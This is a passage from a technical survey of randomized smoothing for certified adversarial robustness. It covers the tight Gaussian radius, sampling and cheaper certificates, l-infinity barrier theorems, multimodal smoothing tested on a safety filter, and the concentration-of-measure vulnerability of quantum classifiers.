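D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1),

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. For the two clouds it equals αd²/(2σ²), and running a classifier on them cannot increase it. Li and colleagues proved that if a perturbation changes the most likely class, the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities is at least

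−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M),

where M is an average of p_A and p_B whose exact form depends on α:

M = (½·p_A^(1−α) + ½·p_B^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The prediction cannot change as long as the divergence between the clouds is below this lower bound. For α = 2, M is the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.18, so the bound is −ln 0.36 = 1.02. The divergence between the clouds is d²/σ², so the prediction is safe up to d = 1.01σ, or 0.51. The best choice of α, near 1.5, increases this distance to 0.52.

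This bound is loose because it summarizes two distributions in one number, their divergence. The condition must therefore hold for every pair of distributions with that divergence, including pairs that shifting a normal distribution cannot produce.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Looking for the worst classifier directly avoids this loss. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) write this search as a minimization over all classifiers that return A with probability p_A for the clean input under noise. The worst classifier is the one that returns A least often for the perturbed input. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time, the prediction is safe.

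The search covers every conceivable classifier, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it in one step. Let X be a noisy copy of the clean input and Y a noisy copy of the perturbed input, with probability densities μ_X and μ_Y. For some threshold t, let S be the set of points z where

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) ≤ t.

If a classifier returns A for X with probability at least P(X ∈ S), then by the lemma it returns A for Y with probability at least P(Y ∈ S).

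To prove this, we compare S with the region where a classifier returns A. That region omits part of S and adds a part outside S. Since the classifier returns A for X at least as often as X falls in S, the added part has at least as much probability under X as the omitted part. Each unit of probability under X comes with at most t units under Y inside S, and more than t outside it. The added part therefore also has at least as much probability under Y as the omitted part, so the classifier returns A for Y at least as often as Y falls in S. The same argument covers classifiers that choose at random.

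Suppose, for example, that there are only three possible noisy images, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the clean input and 20%, 40% and 40% for the perturbed input. The ratios of perturbed to clean probability are then 0.4, 1 and 4. Among classifiers that return A 90% of the time for the clean input, the one that returns A least often for the perturbed input returns it on the images with the lowest ratios, which are the first two. It returns A for the perturbed input 60% of the time.

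### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Cohen and colleagues applied the lemma to normal noise in 2019. Dividing the two densities gives

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio grows with this distance, so the set S consists of all points up to some distance in that direction. This makes S a half-space whose boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, so the worst base classifier is linear.

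The position of the boundary follows from p_A. For noisy copies of the clean input, δ·(X − x) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. The half-space that contains X with probability exactly p_A is

S_A = { z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖·Φ⁻¹(p_A) }.

For noisy copies of the perturbed input, the mean rises to ‖δ‖² and the standard deviation stays the same. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

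P(Y ∈ S_A) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

By the lemma, f returns A for the perturbed input at least this often. For p_A = 0.9 and a perturbation of length σ, this lower bound is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61, the same 61% as in the earlier hypothesis test.

The runner-up needs an upper bound, which the lemma also supplies with the inequalities reversed. The classifier that gains the most votes for B returns B on a half-space at the far end, where the perturbation leads:

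S_B = { z : δ·(z − x) ≥ σ‖δ‖·Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) }.

This set contains X with probability p_B, and

P(Y ∈ S_B) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

Class A stays ahead of B if P(Y ∈ S_A) is larger than P(Y ∈ S_B). Since Φ is increasing, this means

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The other classes need no separate treatment, because each has a probability of at most p_B. The formula still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Such bounds are necessary because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

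For p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If no other class has more than 5% of the votes, the radius rises to 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

### Why no larger radius is possible

The half-spaces from the proof also show that the bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, suppose the base classifier returns A on S_A, B on S_B and other classes in between. This is possible as long as p_A + p_B is at most 1, because the half-spaces then do not overlap. This classifier has exactly the stated p_A and p_B at x, but for the perturbed input it returns B more often than A, so g changes its prediction. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.65 leaves A with Φ(1.28 − 1.30), or about 49% of the votes.

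The construction works in every direction, so p_A and p_B guarantee the prediction against exactly the perturbations in a ball of radius R. The l2 distance follows from the noise, which has the same spread in all directions, rather than from an extra assumption.

R equals the distance at which the prediction changes only for some classifiers. Two-class linear classifiers are among them, since smoothing leaves their predictions unchanged. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) had a score of 5 and a radius of 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives its score a standard deviation of 2.5, so p_A = Φ(5/2.5) = 0.977 and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the exact radius.

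Other classifiers can be much more robust than the formula shows. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that takes a single number and returns B inside an interval around 0 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, a noisy copy of 0 lands outside the interval 54% of the time, so the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1. Noisy copies of any other input land outside even more often, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

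The table compares the radii from all four bounds for σ = 0.5 and two classes.

| p_A | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Total variation | Neyman-Pearson (tight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The total variation bound is almost as good as the tight bound when the vote is close, but poor when nearly all votes agree. A perturbation of length σ can lower the probability of a set by 0.38, but only if that probability starts near 0.69 and ends near 0.31. A class whose probability starts at 0.999 can fall only to 0.98. The total variation bound subtracts 0.38 whatever the starting probability, so its radius can never exceed 1.35σ.

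### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result, published later in 2019 by Salman and colleagues and by Levine and colleagues. For every class, Φ⁻¹ of the class's probability under noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input. Smoothing therefore gives a Lipschitz bound set by the noise level σ rather than by the classifier's weights.

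In the example, the transformed probabilities of A and B are 1.28 and −1.28, a gap of 2.56. With σ = 0.5, each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap shrinks by at most 4 per unit. It therefore cannot close within a distance of 2.56/4 = 0.64, which is the certified radius.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probabilities makes this bound tight. The probabilities themselves also have a Lipschitz constant, about 0.8 for σ = 0.5, but using it directly gives a radius of only 0.50. A probability can change fastest near ½ and more slowly near 0 or 1. Φ⁻¹ stretches the ends of the scale so that the maximum rate is the same everywhere.

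### Estimating the votes

In practice, p_A has to come from a sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and select the most frequent class as the candidate for A.
2. Run f on a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the k copies for which it returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for p_A from k and n.
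4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first round partly by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its probability. The last step uses 1 minus the lower bound as an upper bound for p_B. Cohen and colleagues observed that most votes not cast for A usually go to a single runner-up, so this upper bound is usually close to p_B.

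The confidence bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. If k of n copies vote for A, it is the value of p_A at which the probability of k or more such votes would be α, the user's chosen failure probability. It equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which standard software can compute. If 90 of 100 copies vote for A and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.775, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 for a known p_A of 0.9. The procedure is still used unchanged. For example, *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, short codes that help software recognize altered copies of an image.

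Predicting a class without a certified radius takes much less computation, because it only requires finding the class with the most votes. With 100 copies per ImageNet image, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot make B win, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often abstains.

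With α = 0.001, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take far more noisy copies. The chance never reaches zero, but if all copies agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius.

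The calculation also assumes that the noise is normally distributed, so a tampered random number generator can make the certificate unreliable, just as tampered weights can. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with a generator by changing one bit in every 64. This could distort the measured robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the official US test suite for randomness.

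### How the number of samples caps the radius

Suppose f returns A for every possible input. The true radius is infinite, but n votes out of n do not prove that p_A is 1. The lower bound in this case is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the procedure can return is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001, the cap on the certified radius is 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, and a million copies raise the cap only to 4.35σ. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, so no image can receive a certificate at radius 1, however good the network is. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognize, which tends to lower clean accuracy.

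Certification is slow even below the cap. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card and certified only 500 images. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates from this figure that certifying all 50,000 images in the usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours on one card. *LipNeXt* notes that most evaluations of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer.

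### Cheaper certificates and the guarantees they give up

One way to save time without weakening the guarantee is to stop sampling as soon as the result is clear. Stopping early would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because the user could stop when the samples happened to look favorable. Voracek's 2024 method uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the sampling stops. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, it reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every radius they tested. In 2026, other methods saved more time, but they guarantee less.

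Park and colleagues replace the sampling with a second network, a surrogate that runs once on the clean image and predicts how the votes would turn out. Since the surrogate can overestimate, they calibrate it on held-out images, for which they also run the full sampling. They measure how far each prediction exceeds the sampled lower bound, choose an offset that covers this excess for nearly all of the images, and subtract it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.95 and the offset is 0.04, the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.91) = 0.67. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that from sampling with up to 10,000 copies, and after about 100,000 images the surrogate had saved more computation than its training took.

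The guarantee now holds with high probability for an image drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images. With the original procedure, every image has the same small chance of a false certificate, and fresh noise gives an independent check, whereas a surrogate repeats any error it makes on an image. The certified ball around a clean image applies to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system answers with the surrogate. An image that an attacker has altered no longer comes from the calibration source, so the theorem does not guarantee that the surrogate still agrees with the smoothed classifier on that image.

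Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, cover altered inputs, but their guarantee also holds only on average. Their method adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction for a fixed radius if the network's score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that, averaged over future images, a perturbation within the radius both flips the prediction and gets approval at most 5% of the time. They can do this because of the formula for the worst half-space. With σ = 0.5, a rate below Φ(−1.64 − 0.28), or 2.7%, on clean calibration images with added noise stays below 5% after a shift of 0.14.

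On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the new method reached a certified accuracy of 48.5% with 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to determine the label. Full smoothing reached 56.1% with 2,000 runs. At radius 0.5 the gap widened to 28.0% against 47.6%, partly because the rate on calibration images must then stay below 0.4%, which requires a much stricter threshold. At radius 0.75 the limit would be 0.08%, too low to establish with the 500 or fewer calibration images that Zargarbashi and colleagues used. They suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full procedure. The error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes or kinds of image.

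Lin and colleagues report that their method takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, needs no training on noisy images, and keeps the formal guarantee intact. It approximates the network near the input by a linear function, uses this to derive an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of running the network. This requires access to the network's derivatives and last layer, so the network is no longer a black box. More seriously, the Clopper-Pearson bound now applies to the approximation, and the radius doesn't account for the approximation's error.

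Their results suggest that this error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report correct, certified predictions on 85.4% of images at σ = 0.5. When they sampled the noisy network directly, the correct class had a certifiable majority on only 8.4% of images. A linear approximation is reliable only close to the input, but noise of this strength moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. The reported radii are therefore estimates for a simpler model and do not certify the smoothed network.

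## What the tight smoothing bound leaves out, and its limits in high dimension

The 2019 radius is the largest that can be certified from only the class probabilities at one noise level. A trained network is rarely as bad as the worst classifier with those probabilities, so its smoothed version is usually more robust than the certificate guarantees. The certificates are especially weak against perturbations that change every pixel of a large image slightly. Several papers in 2020 showed that changing the noise distribution cannot fix this if the certificate uses only the class probabilities.

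### Tight relative to what is known

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) extends the search for the worst base classifier to use any set of measurements at the input x. A perturbation is certifiably safe only if it is safe for every base classifier that would give the same measurements. Each new measurement rules out some of these classifiers, so the certified region can only grow.

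It also matters exactly which probability someone has measured. Some systems discard the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then give false certificates. In their example the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% above 1, so class 0 has 57.6% of the counted votes. The formula turns 0.576 into a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Shares of all copies, including the discarded ones, give the correct radius:

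½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1.

The share of counted votes also depends on how many copies survive, and this number changes with the input. Khilji and colleagues proved that such shares alone guarantee no positive radius. If the system kept only copies below −10 or above 10, class 0 would have 90% of the counted votes at a point 0.11 from the boundary, but the formula would give a radius of 1.28. They also found label changes inside the formula's radii with a published filter of this type. The formula remains valid if the surviving copies fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

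### From an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius

A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε has an l2 length of at most ε√d. An l2 radius R therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d. The table shows this l-infinity radius for R = 0.5.

| Images | Values per image (d) | √d | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |
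| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 |

The ImageNet radius is a third of one brightness level, so an attacker limited to this radius cannot change any pixel value in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. A per-pixel radius of 8/255, a common choice in robustness tests, would require an l2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the l2 radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

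Dividing by √d seems to make the certified l-infinity radius smaller than necessary, because the l2 ball also contains perturbations that concentrate their whole length in a few pixels, which an l-infinity attacker cannot use. Noise designed for l-infinity might avoid this, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other distances.

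### The barrier theorems of 2020

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the problem affects every noise distribution. If the noise guarantees an l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier, at every input where p_A exceeds p_B by more than some fixed amount, then its variance must grow in proportion to ε²d in at least 99% of the pixel values.

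1. Shifting the noise by an allowed perturbation can change the probability of any region by at most 0.1. Otherwise a base classifier that favors class A in that region could start with a lead above 0.1 and still lose it.
2. Take a perturbation of length s and look at the noise only along its direction. Cut this line into intervals of length s, so that the shift moves each interval onto the next. By step 1, applied to many intervals at once, no two intervals differ in probability by more than 0.1. Intervals far away have almost no probability, so every interval has at most 0.1. The five intervals around the center then hold at most half of the noise. The other half lies at least 2.5s away, so the mean square of the noise in this direction is at least ½ · (2.5s)², or about 3.1s².
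3. The longest perturbations in l-infinity change every value by +ε or −ε and have length s = ε√d. If d is a power of 2, one can find d of them at right angles to each other, such as (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) for d = 2. By the Pythagorean theorem, the mean squared length of the noise is the sum over these d directions. It is therefore at least d · 3.1ε²d, which is 3.1ε²d per pixel value.

For ε = 8/255 and d = 131,072, slightly fewer values than in an ImageNet photograph, this means a standard deviation of at least 20 per value. Normal noise, with the division by √d, needs a standard deviation of about 90. Better noise could reduce this by at most a constant factor, here 4.5, and the required standard deviation would still grow with √d. Blum and colleagues therefore call the division by √d an almost optimal way to certify l-infinity robustness by smoothing.

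The theorem also covers the l_p distances between l2 and l-infinity. The l_p size of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which gives l2 for p = 2 and approaches l-infinity as p grows. The noise variance per pixel must scale with the input dimension d as d^(1−2/p), which is constant for p = 2 but grows with d for any larger p.

This theorem says how strong the noise must be but does not mention accuracy. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, included it. They allow the noise distribution to differ from input to input, and impose two conditions:

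- A class with a probability of at least ½ + s at some input still has at least ½ everywhere within the radius ε.
- For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, there is some base classifier whose class probabilities under noise differ by at least a fixed amount u.

If s is small compared with u, then ε is at most a constant times 1/√d in l-infinity, and at most a constant in l2 and l1. Gaussian noise achieves these rates, so it is optimal up to a constant factor.

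The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. The first condition keeps the distributions of neighboring inputs close in total variation distance, and the second keeps those of distant inputs apart, so the map must roughly preserve distances. The proof then uses cotype, a classical geometric invariant, to show that any such map for l-infinity must have a distortion that grows with √d.

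Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, also found the barrier. He added noise to each pixel with density proportional to exp(−|z/σ|^p), which is normal for p = 2, and compared the clean and perturbed distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1. For p_A = 0.99, his formula gives an l2 radius of 1.27σ at any image size, but an l4 radius of 0.12σ for CIFAR-10 and 0.045σ for ImageNet. Since this divergence gives looser bounds than the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the result by itself shows a limit of the method, not of the noise. But Hayes notes that Kumar and colleagues, using the same family of noise, found that the l_p radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), the same rate as in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

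These theorems do not prove that smoothing must fail on real images. Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition very mild, because if it fails, no test can reliably tell some pair of distant inputs apart. But two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, have an l-infinity distance of 1, and a classifier can be useful without telling them apart. An all-black image and an all-white one are still easy to tell apart under noise with σ = 3.2, because averaging 150,528 values reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.008. Whether a network can recognize ordinary objects through such noise has to be tested by experiment.

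### More information about the base classifier

The barrier theorems apply to certificates that use only class probabilities, so one way to avoid them is to measure something else as well. Mohapatra and colleagues add the gradient, the rate at which p_A changes as the input moves. They estimate it from the same noisy votes, without access to the network's weights.

Suppose p_A = 0.9 and the gradient is zero. The base classifier then cannot be a half-space, because a half-space with p_A = 0.9 has the largest possible gradient. The worst remaining classifier returns A only between two parallel planes, each 1.64σ from x, so the certified radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ. If the gradient is instead as large as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space. The certified region then grows from a ball to the whole half-space where the classifier returns A, but the l2 radius does not change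 because the nearest unsafe point is still 1.28σ away.

The gradient therefore helps most when the attacker cannot move directly against it. Mohapatra and colleagues found large gains for the l1 norm, which measures the sum of all pixel changes, and for l2 attacks restricted to one color channel. Gains for unrestricted l2 attacks were small.

They also proved that the class probabilities under normal noise equal their Taylor series everywhere. All the derivatives at x therefore determine the smoothed classifier, including its exact robust radius for every distance measure, so no barrier theorem can hold for a method that uses all of them. But in practice, nobody can estimate infinitely many derivatives from a finite number of votes.

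Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, collect votes under a second noise distribution as well as the first. The smoothed classifier still uses only the first, but the worst-case base classifier must now match both vote counts. For two classes, one well-chosen second distribution is enough to give the exact radius. Suppose it covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns A. All of its votes then go to A, and the region has probability p_A under the first distribution. No other region fits both counts, so the base classifier is determined. However, constructing such noise requires knowing the region in advance.

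Their main theorem needs less. It assumes that the base classifier returns the correct class for essentially all normal noise vectors up to some length, such as the shorter half of them. The first noise distribution has more of its probability near the center than normal noise, and the second is the same distribution cut off at a fixed length. For sufficiently large d, the certified l2 radius is then at least

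0.02σ√d.

Dividing by √d gives an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ for any image size, or about 2.5/255 when σ = 0.5. The barrier does not apply here because the second count excludes the base classifiers that the barrier theorems rely on. But the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Half of all normal noise vectors are shorter than about σ√d, so the base classifier has to be right almost everywhere in a ball of roughly that radius.

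Sampling weakens the result further. Even a unanimous vote under the second distribution leaves a small uncertainty, which Li and colleagues found quickly suppresses the growth with √d. Their measured gains are consistent but moderate. The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images, with 100,000 samples per image for both methods.

| Images | l2 radius | One distribution | Two distributions |
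|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Both columns use the special noise that the theorem requires. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods and the 2019 formula did as well or slightly better, so the second distribution had not improved the best known results. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison at an l2 radius of 3 was 10.4%, achieved with a better training method. That radius is a quarter of what an ImageNet certificate for 8/255 needs.

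### Noise for other perturbations

Changing the noise does help for some other distances. For l1, a good choice is uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random number between −λ and λ. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation with l1 size r moves at most a share r/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position, so p_A falls by at most that much. With two classes, the certified l1 radius is therefore

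R = 2λ · (p_A − ½).

Yang and colleagues found that cube-shaped noise is best against l1 attacks when the vote is close to a tie. For λ = 1 and p_A = 0.6, uniform noise certifies an l1 radius of 0.20, and normal noise with the same standard deviation certifies 0.15. At p_A = 0.99, normal noise certifies the larger radius, 1.34 against 0.98. Uniform noise still gave the best overall results in their ImageNet tests. Its certified accuracy was 49% at an l1 radius of 1 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 40% and 14% for the previous best method.

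This doesn't remove the l1 barrier, which limits the radius to a constant however large the image is. Yang and colleagues certified radii about as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many values. For l-infinity, a sphere gets closer to the best shape as d grows. Normal noise is already spherical, so changing its shape can gain little when d is large.

Working out the mathematics for a new noise distribution can be laborious. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, replace it with a numerical search that works for any continuous noise and any l_p distance. The search looks for the smallest perturbation that could change the prediction and returns its size as the radius. With this method they found distributions that outperform normal noise in l2 and Laplace noise, the earlier standard choice, in l1. The method is useful for comparing noise distributions, but the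 radius is approximate and will be too large if the search misses the smallest perturbation, so the result is weaker than a proof.

### Text and mixed inputs

Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so adding a small number to a token makes no sense. A common form of noise instead replaces each token with a random one with probability β. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still identifies the worst base classifier, but many noisy texts can now have the same ratio of perturbed to clean probability, and the classifier may have to return A on only part of such a group. In the earlier example with three noisy images, suppose p_A is 70% instead of 90%. The worst classifier then always returns A on the first image, which has probability 50% for the clean input and 20% for the perturbed one. It returns A half of the time on the second image, which has probability 40% for both. For the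 perturbed input, it therefore returns A with probability 20% + 20% = 40%.

Some systems take both text and images as input, and an attacker can change both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, show that separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose p_A is 0.9 and the noisy text takes one of two forms, with probabilities of 80% and 20% if the text is clean and 50% each if it is perturbed. If the attacker changes only the text, A keeps at least 75% of the votes. If the attacker changes only the image, by 1.2σ, A keeps at least 53%. Either change alone leaves A with a majority, but both together can reduce its share to 46%.

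The joint bound comes from multiplying the two probability ratios. For each form of the text, the worst classifier accepts images up to some distance in the direction of the perturbation, and this distance is larger when the text ratio is low. A single threshold on the product determines all these distances. Because the image noise is continuous, the product has no ties, and a one-dimensional search finds the threshold that matches p_A. If only the text or only the image changes, the bound reduces to the known tight bound for that case.

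Delattre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe combinations of text and images. They selected memes whose text and image each look safe but are unsafe together, and let the attacker append tokens to the text and alter the image. Among 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average l2 radius for the image was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image.

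These radii are large mainly because the filter flags a pair if the probability of an "unsafe" vote exceeds 0.0046%, about one noisy copy in 22,000, rather than requiring a majority. With this threshold, an input on which half of the copies vote "unsafe" has a certified image radius of 3.91σ, whereas a majority vote would give 0. The low threshold risks many false alarms, though the image noise alone caused no "unsafe" predictions in the paper's check. If the attacker could also replace tokens within the text, the joint certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average, since changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe message safe.

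Scholten and colleagues provide a more modular method that can reuse existing certificates for discrete and continuous data. The radius it certifies cannot exceed a limit set by the noise parameters, however robust the classifier is. The joint bound of Delattre and colleagues is not modular in this way, and it is also tight only when nothing but p_A is known about the classifier. They suggest adding a Lipschitz constant of the base classifier, which would enlarge the radius, but the method would no longer treat the classifier as a black box.

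## Whether quantum classifiers become fragile as they grow

The l-infinity barrier for smoothing tightens as images gain pixels, and dimension grows much faster with added qubits than with added pixels. A state of n qubits is a list of d = 2ⁿ complex numbers, so ten qubits have 1,024 dimensions and twenty have over a million. Liu and Wittek (2019) argued in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* that this growth makes every quantum classifier easy to attack. If that holds for realistic inputs, large quantum classifiers can have only tiny certified radii, because a certified radius never exceeds the distance to the nearest state with a different prediction.

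### Why random states lie near a decision boundary

Suppose a classifier measures the first of n qubits many times and returns the more frequent outcome. Let p₀ be the probability of outcome 0, so that the decision boundary is at p₀ = ½. If we draw the input uniformly at random from all pure states, p₀ is ½ on average, with a standard deviation of

1 / (2√(d + 1)).

The standard deviation of p₀ over random states is 0.29 for one qubit, 0.016 for ten and 0.0005 for twenty. It shrinks because p₀ adds up the contributions of half the state's amplitudes, and with many amplitudes the random differences average out. Changing p₀ by a small amount takes a perturbation of about the same size in trace distance. With twenty qubits, an attacker can therefore change about 95% of the predictions with perturbations no larger than 0.001.

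The same happens with other classifiers because of a geometric fact, the concentration of measure. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the plane of the equator covers 10% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same band covers 99.8%, so nearly every point in one hemisphere is close to the other hemisphere. More generally, nearly every point is close to any region that covers at least half of the surface.

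Liu and Wittek use a version of this fact for the operations that prepare a quantum state from a fixed starting state. If a set contains at least half of these operations, the share that lies further than ε from the set is at most √2·exp(−ε²d/4). The trace distance between the two prepared states is at most ε. The proof then takes two steps:

1. Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Enlarge this error set to include everything within a distance ε₁. Once √2·exp(−ε₁²d/4) is below μ, the enlarged set contains at least half of all inputs. Otherwise the inputs outside it would be a majority, and some error would have to lie within ε₁ of them. But by construction they are all further than ε₁ from every error.
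2. Enlarge the set again by ε₂. The share of inputs still outside is now at most √2·exp(−ε₂²d/4). Call this share γ.

Adding the two distances gives

ε = (2/√d) · (√ln(√2/μ) + √ln(√2/γ)).

*Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) states the bound in this form. Liu and Wittek's own formula adds the squares of the distances instead, which makes the result up to √2 times too small. For an error rate of 1% and γ = ½, the bound is 6.5/√d. At least half of all random states then have a misclassified state within that trace distance, which halves with every two additional qubits, from 0.20 for ten qubits to 0.006 for twenty.

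The trace distance declines in proportion to 1/√d, which is still exponential in the number of qubits. The literature often gives a faster rate, 1/d, which comes from Liu and Wittek's conversion of ε into fidelity. That conversion relies on an inequality that does not hold in general. The classifier that measures one qubit is a counterexample. With twenty qubits, p₀ typically differs from ½ by about 0.0005, and a perturbation with a trace distance of a few millionths is too small to move it to ½.

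Liu and Wittek also consider a user who wants to check input states prepared by someone else for tampering. They estimate that the check takes at least about d⁴ copies of the state. With the corrected rate, the same argument gives about d², which is roughly a million copies for ten qubits and a trillion for twenty. Either scaling would cancel an exponential speed advantage over classical computers.

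### What the result assumes

The result holds for any classifier, but it assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly from all pure states (the Haar distribution). It also assumes that every such state has a correct label, although almost none corresponds to an image or anything else a user would want to classify. The error rate μ must be above zero and must not shrink exponentially with the dimension d. If μ only halves with each additional qubit, the distance to the nearest error still shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. The theorem shows that a misclassified state exists nearby, but not that an attacker can find or prepare it.

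### Attacks in simulation and on a quantum processor

Attacks on actual classifiers do not depend on the uniform assumption. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) simulated quantum classifiers on an ordinary computer and attacked them with gradient methods already used against neural networks. Perturbations too small to notice fooled classifiers for handwritten digits, simulated images from cold-atom experiments and quantum states of a magnetic material. Adversarial training made the classifiers much more robust, but only to the attack used in training.

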